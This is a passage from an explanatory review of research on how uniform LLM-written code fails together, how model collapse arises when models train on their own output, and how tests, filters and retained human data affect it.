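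Developers can counteract this. When Le Bronnec and colleagues added a reward for programs unlike the others in the same batch, variety rose in 77% of comparisons, and success on a single attempt rose by 16.4 points, compared with 9.5 under the ordinary reward. On the hardest set of problems, however, one model did no better than with the ordinary reward. Rewarding variety alone made the programs more varied but ruined their correctness. JPlag measures the structure of code, so some of the added variety may be different ways to write the same algorithm.

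### What uniform code gains and costs

A programmer who needs one working program may be better off with the common method, which is often the safest. In one of Narula and colleagues' tasks, models told to act as a computer science professor used an advanced method based on matrices in 43% of their programs, and 80% of all their programs passed the tests. When told to act as a junior developer, the models never used that method, and all their programs passed.

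The main risk of uniform programs is that they can fail together. Engineers sometimes have several teams write the same program independently and use the output that most versions agree on, so that one faulty version does no harm. This works only if the versions fail on different inputs. In a 1986 experiment, 27 students each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their programs failed on the same inputs much more often than would be expected by chance.

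In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to recent coding agents. They obtained 48 working programs in three languages and ran each on a million random inputs. Twenty-seven programs never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. The task requires the smallest circle that encloses three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle can be enormous, while the smallest enclosing circle is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Programs in all three languages and from several companies' agents contained this mistake. The 1986 students also shared mistakes in geometry, so similarity among the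 models may not fully explain the overlap.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. More than half of the single-program average came from one bad program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs can outvote. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because at least two of their programs shared a fault.

Using different models reduces the overlap in failures but leaves much of it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by 12 models on 224 problems and found that 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance. Their estimate of chance treats all ordinary tests as equally hard, so some of this overlap comes from hard tests. Groups of five programs from more than one model gained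 44% of the reliability that voting would add if failures were independent, compared with 24% for groups of five from a single model.

Neither experiment measured human programs on the same tests. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, measured both programs by 14 models and old human submissions for three contest problems. They calculated how much less often both programs in a pair fail than a single program does. On one problem, where programs failed one time in 10,000 on average, joint failures were 168 times rarer than single failures for human pairs and 3,344 times rarer for model pairs. If failures were independent, joint failures would have been 10,000 times rarer. On another problem, where programs were more reliable, human pairs did better, with joint failures 2,093 times rarer than single failures, compared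 with 1,206 times for model pairs. These figures depend on the few faulty programs left in a very reliable pool, so their exact size means little. But they give no sign that programs from a mixture of models generally share more faults than programs from a crowd of people.

In most of Almeida and colleagues' comparisons, the best pairs combined a human-written program with a model-written one. On the first problem, joint failures in these mixed pairs were 6,342 times rarer than failures of a single program. Almeida and colleagues chose human programs from before language models were common, so the advantage may be smaller for programs that people write today with a model's help.

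## Models trained repeatedly on their own text

The comparisons so far cover the output of one generation of models. Claim 4 is that a model trained on such output becomes narrower still. Most researchers have tested this on ordinary prose or pictures. They used models far smaller than commercial ones because every test requires a chain of models, each trained on the output of the one before.

### The experiment in *Nature*

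Shumailov and colleagues define model collapse as a process in which models' output pollutes the training data of later models, which then misperceive reality. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to that distribution and often varies much less. They name three kinds of error that can build up over the generations:

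- Statistical approximation error arises because each generation learns from a finite sample, from which rare items can be missing by chance. Shumailov and colleagues consider this the primary kind.
- Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the true distribution. A single bell curve fits data with two humps badly, however much data there is.
- Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of objective, and would remain even with unlimited data and a fully flexible model.

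For their main experiment, the researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model released by Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, and they trained the next model on it. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

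Each generation's score was its perplexity on real test articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to each actual token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations received none of the original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each new round included a random 10% of the original data, the increase was minor. But those runs also made ten passes over the training data instead of five, so the original text may not explain the whole difference.

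With each generation, a growing share of the models' output was text to which the first model assigned a high probability, as one would expect if rare content was disappearing. But later generations also produced text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with prose about architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by tail color. Penalizing repetition did not help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

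Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which keeps the five most likely partial continuations at each step and returns the most likely one at the end. Like a low temperature, this favors likely text. The experiment therefore combines chance losses with a preference for common answers, and we cannot tell from it how much damage each did.

### Sampling drift

Sampling drift can remove rare items by chance. Suppose each model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, and the next dataset consists of 1,000 independent draws from the current model at temperature 1. An item with a frequency of 0.001 should appear once on average, but the probability that it never appears is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and it cannot return unless somebody adds it from outside.

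The item may also become more common. It has a 37% chance of appearing once, an 18% chance of appearing twice and an 8% chance of appearing three or more times. Its average count is one, so its expected frequency in the next generation is still 0.001. Drift alone therefore does not push output towards the average answer. After ten rounds the item has vanished from about 84% of such chains, but in the others its frequency averages about 0.006, six times the original. If the process runs long enough, only one item remains. As Shumailov and colleagues point out, each item's chance of being the last one equals its original share, so this rare item would be the last one in one chain in a thousand.

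An item's survival depends on how many copies of it the sample is likely to contain. In the invented corpus of date programs, each of the 4,000 rare libraries appeared in 50 of the million programs. If every round draws a new million programs, ten rounds of drift would on average remove fewer than one of the 4,000. If every round draws only 10,000, each library appears in half a program on average, and about 2,400 of them disappear in the first round. With large corpora, then, drift mainly threatens things with only a handful of examples. If each sample is as large as the corpus, a trick that one programmer wrote up once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the corpus holds a thousand items or a trillion.

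### Sharpening

Sharpening shifts output toward the more common choice. Suppose programmers solve a task by one method 70% of the time and by another 30% of the time, and a model has learned this split exactly. Sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the shares and rescales them to total 100%, which gives about 84% and 16%. If a new model learns that split exactly and is sampled at the same temperature, its output splits 97/3, and a third round gives 99.9/0.1. Each round squares the odds, so after *n* rounds they are (7/3) raised to the power 2ⁿ. Larger samples do not prevent this shift, because it does not come from random sampling error.

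*Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that with a low temperature and nearly perfect training, almost every starting point leads to a single output that completely dominates the data.

Training a model on its own answers can sharpen it even when developers don't choose a low temperature. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Even though they sampled at temperature 1, the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens, fell by 60% over four rounds.

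In theory, training a model on exact samples from its own distribution has no systematic effect. Training on an answer *y* moves the model in the direction ∇log *p*(*y*), which raises that answer's probability. The model produces *y* with probability *p*(*y*), so the average update is Σ *p*(*y*) ∇log *p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Expected frequencies stay constant under drift for the same reason.

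Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two departures from this ideal. They used top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, here 95%. They also trained the model on each answer twice, which pulls it towards that answer instead of towards its whole distribution.

| How they ran the loop | Entropy kept per round |
| --- | --- |
| Top-p sampling, two passes | 79.5% |
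| Exact sampling, two passes | 85.6% |
| Top-p sampling, two passes over half the answers | 88.1% |
| Top-p sampling, one pass | 94.4% |
| Exact sampling, one pass | 100.3% |

The last result and the one for exact sampling with two passes each come from a single run, but the pattern fits the theory. The *Nature* experiment used beam search and five or ten passes, which made both problems worse, so sharpening may well have caused much of the damage it found.

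As the answers narrowed in this experiment, overall accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the fifth of the questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. Filtering by confidence seemed to speed up the narrowing. When Sumit and colleagues trained only on the half of the answers that the model was surest of, entropy fell faster than with a random half, although they tried this only once.

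### Keeping the original data

Both calculations assume that each round discards all earlier data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested adding the new data to the old. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. They had each model write a new collection of the same size, then trained the next model from scratch, either on the new stories alone or on those plus all earlier ones.

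When new stories replaced old ones, the error on test stories rose from round to round, and faster at temperature 0.3 than at temperature 1. By the eighth round, a model with 125 million parameters was writing words like "possibilitant". When new stories were added to the old ones instead, the error stayed level or fell at both temperatures. The larger amount of data cannot fully explain the difference, because the error also rose, though more slowly, when ever larger collections of purely synthetic stories replaced the old ones. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the first dataset but does not compare human and machine writing.

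As a simple example, suppose somebody estimates a single unknown number by averaging *T* measurements, each with random noise of variance σ². The first estimate, *m*₁, has error variance σ²/*T*. They then generate *T* artificial measurements centered on *m*₁, with the same noise variance.

If each batch replaces the last, the new estimate is *m*₂ = *m*₁ + *e*₂, where *e*₂ is a fresh error with variance σ²/*T*. Each later batch adds another such error, so after *n* batches the variance of the estimate is *n*σ²/*T*.

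If the batches accumulate, the estimate after *i* batches is the average of them all. The earlier *i* − 1 batches average *m*ᵢ₋₁, and the new one averages *m*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ. Together they average *m*ᵢ₋₁ + *e*ᵢ/*i*. Dividing an error by *i* divides its variance by *i*², so after *n* batches the total variance is σ²/*T* times (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²). This sum stays below π²/6, about 1.645, for every *n*.

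Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Under accumulation, the expected test error is σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1) times the sum of 1/*i*². Under replacement, it is the same factor times *n*, as Dohmatob and colleagues had shown earlier. The table gives the error variance in the single-number example as a multiple of the first estimate's variance. For comparison, the final column assumes that every batch consists of real measurements.

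| Batches so far | New batch replaces old | Larger synthetic set replaces old | All batches kept | All batches real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

After 100 rounds, the original batch makes up only 1% of the data, yet the error has almost stopped growing. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a wider class of models. However, *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites work by Barzilai and Shamir showing that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

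### The same curve, collapsed or not

The models in the "all batches kept" column have collapsed by one definition but not by another. They have not collapsed by Gerstgrasser and colleagues' standard, because their error stays bounded. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is significantly larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard they have collapsed, because their error after ten batches is 15 times as large. They are also worse than the first model, with an error of 1.55 after adding nine synthetic batches, compared with 1 for the original batch alone.

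In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. In their formula, synthetic data adds an extra term to the test error. This term is larger for larger models when the synthetic data differs a lot from the real data, although this can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly. In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) say that even 1% synthetic data can be enough to cause this kind of collapse, and that neither a larger model nor a larger dataset reliably prevents it. The theorems of Dohmatob and Gerstgrasser and their colleagues can both be true, because an error can stop growing and still be too high. This distinction explains much of the disagreement between Gerstgrasser and colleagues and their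 critics.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues summarize an earlier paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, *A Tale of Tails*, as a study of scaling laws for synthetic data that lacks rare items. Scaling laws describe how error falls as training data grows. Enough real data prevents collapse, but no amount of purely synthetic data restores the original scaling law. In the date library example, if machine-written programs never use any of the 4,000 rare libraries, a model learns no more about those libraries from a billion such programs than from a thousand. The rare libraries account for a fifth of the original programs, and the model stops improving on that fifth.

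In their position paper, Schaeffer and colleagues object more to the experiments than to the theorems. According to Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues, Schaeffer's group criticizes many studies for simulating collapse in unrealistic settings, such as training on synthetic data alone. This criticism is a good reason not to treat the *Nature* result as a forecast, because no developer has to discard the old corpus. It applies less to *Strong Model Collapse*, which assumes a mixture of real and synthetic data.

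Besides unlimited growth in error, Gerstgrasser and colleagues list three other outcomes that are called collapse: convergence on one or a few outputs, convergence on uniform randomness, and amplification of flaws that earlier models introduced. The first two are opposites, and temperature can produce either, so a developer who fixes one may cause the other. Repeated sampling at a temperature below 1 drives the 70/30 split towards 100/0, while a temperature above 1 drives it towards 50/50.

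### Whether rare items survive

Bounded error does not guarantee that rare items survive. The theorem bounds the average error caused by noise in the regression model's *d* estimated weights, and that model has no rare items.

Accumulation protects rare items against drift. An item in the original data stays in the corpus, so if one batch misses it, the next model can still learn it from the older data and produce it again. But accumulation only slows sharpening. In the example with two methods, suppose every round samples at temperature 0.5 and adds a batch as large as the original data. The table shows the more common method's share of the training corpus.

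| Synthetic batches so far | New batch replaces old | All batches kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 84.5% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 96.7% | 82.2% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 85.5% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% | 93.4% |

When every batch is kept, all the original examples of the less common method remain after nine rounds, but the method's share has fallen from 30% to under 7% and keeps falling.

Rarer items fare worse. At temperature 0.5, a batch of a million date programs contains about 32 that use any of the 4,000 rare libraries, and later batches contain fewer. After nine such batches, each rare library still has its 50 original programs, but the corpus has grown to ten million programs and the rare libraries' combined share has fallen from 20% to 2%. Developers may not train on everything they have collected. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively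 on Each Other's Outputs?*, examined how the makers of Llama, GPT and Phi updated their models, and concluded that accumulating data and then training on a sample of it best describes real practice. If a developer draws a million programs from the ten million, each rare library gets five on average, and about 21 of the 4,000 get none. After 99 synthetic batches, a sample of the same size would include half a program per rare library on average, and about 2,400 libraries would get none. The developer would still have the original programs, and could deliberately include more of them if it knew which libraries were rare.

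These numbers are based on the assumptions that nobody writes new programs by hand and that all synthetic programs come from sharpened sampling. Results were milder in the experiments with children's stories, where the average error under accumulation did not rise even at temperature 0.3. But those experiments covered few rounds, and average error on simple stories is a weak test of whether rare content is lost.

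Gerstgrasser and colleagues found more direct evidence when they trained a chain of image models on 200,000 photographs of faces. With accumulation, the test error grew much more slowly than with replacement, and the generated faces still varied in major respects such as gender. But the faces became less varied overall, and the models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses and accessories.

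Even a count of rare items can be misleading. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained image models on small sets of clothing pictures that mixed new real pictures with generated ones, some of which they had distorted. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of its original level. The distortion had caused the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the typical bags less typical. The number of programs that import a rare library could likewise hold steady while fewer of them use it correctly.

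Estimates of how much outside data prevents collapse differ widely. *Lost in Retraining* (2025) studies exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the bell curve, and finds that a single outside data point may be enough. King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) presents this as a possible way to prevent collapse in all cases. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that models need more human data than earlier work implied, and cites evidence that small fixed proportions are not enough. A single data point might keep a bell curve from shrinking to nothing, but it cannot supply rare knowledge about 4,000 libraries.

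### Ignoring what the model already knows

Developers can also change how a model learns from a contaminated corpus. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi et al., *npj Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) starts from the observation that a model gives higher probabilities to its own text than to text it has not seen. Its method, truncated cross-entropy, skips every token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the tokens the model is less sure about have more influence on training.

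They tested this on two models with about a billion parameters each, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Google's Gemma family. In each of six stages, the latest model rewrote the whole previous dataset, and they added one new portion of human text. The human share fell from 100% in the first stage to about 15% in the last. To measure what the models retained, they gave each model passages with one true and one false continuation, and counted an answer as correct if the model gave the true one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and they defined failure as a score below 75%.

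On facts from the first portion of text, the Llama model failed between the first and second generations with ordinary training, and after three rounds of regeneration with the new method. The paper gives the improvement as 2.3 times in its abstract and 1.7 times in its conclusion. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) reports it as tolerance for 2.3 times the proportion of synthetic data, but the figure measures how long the model lasted in a loop with a fixed schedule of proportions. The gain was smaller on a mixture of general tests after five rounds. Llama averaged 55.5% with the new method and 52.9% without it, and Gemma gained less than a point.

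The design is also harsher than accumulation as Gerstgrasser and colleagues define it. They kept the original data in the corpus unchanged. Here, the models rewrote the old human text at every stage, so by the end the first portion had been rewritten several times. Public archives usually keep the old version of a page or program, so this design is more of a stress test than a simulation.

In Sumit and colleagues' loop, truncated cross-entropy reduced sharpening only a little. The model kept 83.3% of its entropy per round, compared with 79.5% under ordinary training. Training on each answer once kept 94.4%. These results may not carry over to a corpus that also contains plenty of human writing, because the model was learning from its own trivia answers and almost all of the data was synthetic.

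### Several models learning from each other

All the chains so far use one model per generation, but text on the internet comes from many. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, repeated the *Nature* design with groups of 1, 2, 4 and 16 models. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among the models in a group. In each of ten rounds, every model wrote new text by beam search, and the researchers pooled the results, shuffled them and divided them among the models again.

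A single model did best at first, because it had all the data, but its perplexity then rose quickly. With OPT-125m, it had the lowest average perplexity only over periods of fewer than four rounds, and groups of four had the lowest over all ten. Groups of 16 started badly, since each model had only a sixteenth of the text, but they improved over time. Dividing the text among more models helped more when the models or the datasets were larger. Adding 10% original text each round or sampling at a higher temperature also reduced collapse, but Hodel and West found that the number of models mattered more.

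One explanation is that the models make different errors, so pooling their text dilutes each one's mistakes, much as the vote among chess players removed individual blunders. This requires the models to differ. Hodel and West's models began as identical copies and differed only in being trained on non-overlapping slices of the data. Commercial models share more of their training data. According to Vu and colleagues, GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On programming problems, the 24 models in DivAlgo tended to favor the same method, so pooling their programs added less variety than one might hope. A group of such models probably behaves more like a smaller group of different ones. Hodel and West measured average perplexity, which does not show whether any particular rare fact survived.

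Vu and colleagues studied models that start with shared public data and their own private data, then train partly on each other's output. They analyzed this mathematically for linear regression and ran experiments with language models. A model can learn things from another model's output that were missing from its own data. In the regression analysis, each model's expected estimate at first depends only on the public data and its own private data, but over the rounds it comes to depend on every model's private data. If one company's private corpus covers the obsolete calendar and its model writes about it publicly, other companies' models can learn about it. Training on machine-written text can therefore spread rare knowledge as well as erode it, provided that the first model's output includes that knowledge. The models' performance on shared tasks also becomes more alike, which reduces the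 differences that made Hodel and West's groups more resistant to collapse.

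## Code models retrained on their own programs

In the loops built on encyclopedia articles and children's stories, researchers had no automatic way to tell good generated passages from bad ones. With code, developers can compile the generated programs, run them against tests, and use the results to filter what goes into the next round of training. Nevertheless, models lost most of their programming ability within five rounds in some experiments on code, while in others they improved with every round.

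### Five rounds, four models

Song and colleagues ran the most direct test of claim 4 for code. They used four open models with one to seven billion parameters: SantaCoder, StarCoder2, Qwen2.5-Coder and Code Llama. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. The fine-tuned model then wrote the programs for the next round. They ran five rounds for every model under each of these rules:

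- With no gate, every program enters the training data.
- The compile gate accepts a program if Python can compile it. This shows that the syntax is valid, but Python does not run the program.
- The style gate accepts programs that have at least 50 tokens and do not repeat themselves too much.
- For the likelihood gate, the model writes 20,000 programs, and the researchers keep the quarter that the same model finds most predictable.
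- For self-review, the model again writes 20,000 programs. The researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the verdicts "good" and "bad" for each one, and keep the top quarter.

Song and colleagues call the compile and style gates "human-style" because their rules stay fixed while the model changes, but no person reviewed the code. None of the gates ran unit tests. The paper mentions no human-written programs in the training data of the main runs, so each round's programs replaced the previous round's, as in the harshest version of the *Nature* experiment.

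### What a gate does to the training data

One formula covers all of these rules. Let *p*(*c*|*x*) be the probability that the model writes program *c* for task *x*, and let *r*(*c*, *x*) be the probability that the gate accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

*q*(*c*|*x*) = *p*(*c*|*x*) *r*(*c*, *x*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) is the sum of *p*(*c*|*x*) *r*(*c*, *x*) over all programs, or the share of the output that gets through. If the gate accepts every program with the same probability κ, then *Z* is also κ, the two cancel, and *q* equals *p*. Such a gate makes the training data more expensive to produce and changes nothing else.

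Suppose 20% of the programs a model writes for a task are correct, 50% compile but are wrong, and 30% do not compile.

| Gate | Right | Wrong, but compiles | Does not compile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Accepts one program in four at random | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Compile gate | 29% | 71% | 0% |
| Tests that catch every mistake | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the compile gate, wrong programs still outnumber right ones by five to two. Repeating the gate in later rounds cannot change that ratio, because once everything the model writes compiles, the gate removes nothing.

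Song and colleagues use the formula to explain how self-review could fail. They prove that if a model comes to score all its own programs alike, its review has the same effect as no review. The proof assumes uniform scores, so it does not show that self-review will lead to them. The same algebra applies to an external gate. By the fifth round, the compile gate rejected only 10.2% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs.

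They also prove that a model's review stays close to an external one as long as its errors are small compared with the share of programs that should pass. If a reviewer accepts every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones, 95% of the programs it accepts are correct when half of all programs are, but only 51% when 5% of all programs are. As the model gets worse, incorrect programs therefore make up more of the training data that the same reviewer accepts.

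The self-review gate in the experiment was also handicapped by a quota that made it keep a quarter of the programs, however bad they were. When only 5% are correct, even a perfect reviewer with that quota keeps four wrong programs for every correct one. The likelihood gate is a form of sharpening, since it keeps the programs to which the model already assigns the highest probability.

### How far the models fell

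The main measure was pass@1 on HumanEval+, which has the same 164 short Python problems as HumanEval but more tests. The table shows the scores before retraining and after five rounds.

| Model | Before | No gate | Compile | Style | Likelihood | Self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 8.5% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 6.1% | 6.1% | 10.4% |
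| StarCoder2 | 27.4% | 10.4% | 8.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 11.0% | 13.4% | 15.9% |

Song and colleagues conclude that stable retraining needs checks from outside the model. These scores fit that conclusion poorly, because self-review produced the highest final score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, a set of basic Python problems, self-review was best for none of them. The compile gate was best for Qwen2.5-Coder, the style gate was best for SantaCoder, and the other two did best without a gate.

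Neither ranking deserves much weight. The paper describes 200 attempts per problem, but every HumanEval+ score after retraining is a whole multiple of 1/164, which is what one attempt per problem would produce. SantaCoder's scores of 7.3%, 7.9% and 10.4% correspond to 12, 13 and 17 solved problems, and chance could easily account for a gap of five. Another of the paper's experiments also suggests a lot of noise, because the compile gate appeared to work better with a fifth of its decisions wrong than with none wrong. Song and colleagues reversed some of the gate's decisions at random and measured how much of its original HumanEval score the model kept after five rounds. The model kept 23% with the gate intact, 4% with one decision in twenty reversed, and 26% with one in five reversed.

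The fall itself is much too large to be due to chance. Qwen2.5-Coder went from 61 solved problems to between 7 and 20, depending on the gate. It did even worse on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder contest problems, dropping from 23.8% to between 2% and 5.3% after one round and to below 1% after five. Under every gate, the model's ability to solve hard problems disappeared first.

Much of this damage came in the first round, so repeated retraining cannot explain it. SantaCoder without a gate fell from 17.1% to 9.2% in that round, then only to 7.3% over the next four. Qwen2.5-Coder with the compile gate fell from 37.2% to 12.2% in its first round. The fine-tuning may have been too intensive. In SantaCoder's first ungated round, the training loss (the average −log *p*) was 0.06, which corresponds to a probability of about 94% per token. Either the model had nearly memorised the programs,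 or they were so repetitive that it could predict them easily. Song and colleagues did not include a comparison in which the same models were fine-tuned in the same way on 5,000 human programs, so it is unclear how much of the first drop came from the programs being machine-written.

With the compile gate, more programs passed a check that involved running them. In a sample of 500 programs from the tenth round of a longer run, 89.4% passed, compared with 34.6% from the fifth round without a gate. But the check also passed programs that stopped because a library was missing. Only 11.4% of the gated programs ran cleanly, and another 78% passed despite failing to import something. Neither outcome shows that a program performs the task in the prompt.

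Adding a little outside code did not prevent the decline either. In one comparison, a model kept 36% of its starting score after five rounds with no gate and 25% with a gate. With a gate and 5% fresh, verified code in each round's data, it kept 18%. The results are noisy, so this is only weak evidence that the outside code did harm.

### Ten generations of code without a gate

A second experiment follows the *Nature* design more closely. It appears in *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a review of common mistakes in security research on language models. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-Coder model with half a billion parameters on 50,000 Python samples. The model then wrote a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model, and they repeated this for ten generations. The starting dataset's name includes "exec-filter", which suggests that someone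 had run its programs and discarded the ones that failed. Nobody filtered the later datasets.

Evertz and colleagues used the first fine-tuned model to measure the perplexity of each generation's programs. Both the average and the spread rose from generation to generation. Sharpening alone would have made later programs more predictable to the first model, so the later models must have been drifting towards code that it would rarely have written. The researchers interpret this as a loss of quality. That is plausible, but they did not test whether the programs worked, and an unusual program can be correct. Their result therefore shows that code models drift when they train only on their own output, but not how much ability they lose.

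In ten of the 72 peer-reviewed security papers that the team examined, researchers trained a model on machine-generated data in a way that risked model collapse. None of the ten papers discussed the risk.

### Letting tests choose the programs

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, changed only the gate. They first trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on 300 solutions to introductory contest problems. It then solved 20.4% of 470 other problems with one attempt at each. They had it write eight programs for each of 1,500 training problems and built several training sets of 1,300 programs each from these. They then trained on each set together with the same reference solutions.

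The model's pass@1 rose to 25.5% when it was retrained on programs that had passed every test, and to about 22.5% when it was retrained on programs that had passed at least half of the tests but not all. It stayed at about 20.3% when the programs had valid syntax but had failed at least one test.

Training on the syntax-only set reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts from 41.5% to about 38.3%, even though its average success (pass@1) was unchanged. This is the kind of narrowing that claim 4 predicts. Training on fully tested programs instead raised the share to 44.8%.

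The gain in pass@1 was nearly proportional to the share of generated programs that were correct. In a larger series of runs with the number of programs fixed, pass@1 rose by 7.4 points when all the programs were correct, 3.6 points when half were, and 1.9 points when a quarter were. Generating more candidates did not make up for weak checking. Drawing 32 programs per problem instead of eight added 1.6 points when programs had to pass every test to be kept, but made no measurable difference when passing only some tests was enough.

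A second round with the strict gate added another 2.6 points on a subset of 150 problems. The number of training problems for which the model wrote at least one fully correct program also rose, from 527 to 660. Each round therefore gave the next one correct programs for problems that previously had none, so the training data covered more problems rather than collapsing onto fewer.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect with a larger model that writes small video games. The gate started each game in the engine and rejected it if any part failed to load. On 25 tasks from types of game the model had not trained on, the share of games that started cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. When the first round instead used a lenient gate, which had accepted 887 of 888 candidates, the share barely changed, at 8.6%.

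A game can start without matching its description, so the researchers had a separate model judge whether each one matched. Games that both started and matched rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per hundred attempts, so the model did get better at making the requested games. But if the two sets of figures are comparable, the number that started, which is what the gate checked, grew faster. The share of working games that matched their description would then have fallen from 57% to 34%.

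Reinforcement learning can make this kind of selection continuous. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a model that plants bugs in software repositories and then learns to repair them. Tests specify what the repaired program must do, and they, not the model, determine whether a repair has succeeded. Training that kept producing new bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier rounds.

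### Gains without any tests

Some models have improved without tests, so tests are not the whole explanation. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, had Qwen3-4B review its own answers without running any code. The model checked each answer in three stages, for consistency with the question, factual accuracy and correctness. It repeated the check several times at each stage, and only answers that passed every time entered the training data. After one round, pass@1 on two sets of contest problems rose by 8.3 points overall. Training on unfiltered answers instead lowered the score on both sets.

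This self-review was far more demanding than the one in Song and colleagues' experiment. The model was more capable, could reason before giving a verdict, and did not have to accept bad programs to fill a quota. So a model's judgement of its own work can be a useful filter, at least for one round. Lee and Liang did not test whether it stays useful when the same model trains repeatedly on its own verdicts.

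Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple (2026) removed even this check in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*. They had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems and fine-tuned them on the results, discarding only empty answers and one-line stubs. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained the most, with its pass@1 rising from 42.4% to 55.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in five attempts rose even more, from 53.5% to 71.6%.

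The researchers explain this by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions only one token is right, such as the name of a variable that the program must use again. At others several are reasonable, because the program could continue with a loop or with a function that calls itself. A low temperature prevents mistakes at the first kind of position but suppresses alternatives at the second, while a high temperature allows the alternatives but also the mistakes. The researchers sampled programs at altered temperatures, cut off unlikely tokens, and trained the model on the results. This made stray mistakes rarer at positions where one token was right and kept several options open at the others.

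An extreme version of the experiment supports this account. The model generated its training data at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off, so about 62% of the outputs contained no usable code and many turned into gibberish. Training on this data still raised pass@1 to 48.1%. The model is very unlikely to have learned better programming from such examples. More likely, the training changed how it spread probability over tokens, so that it used knowledge it already had more often.

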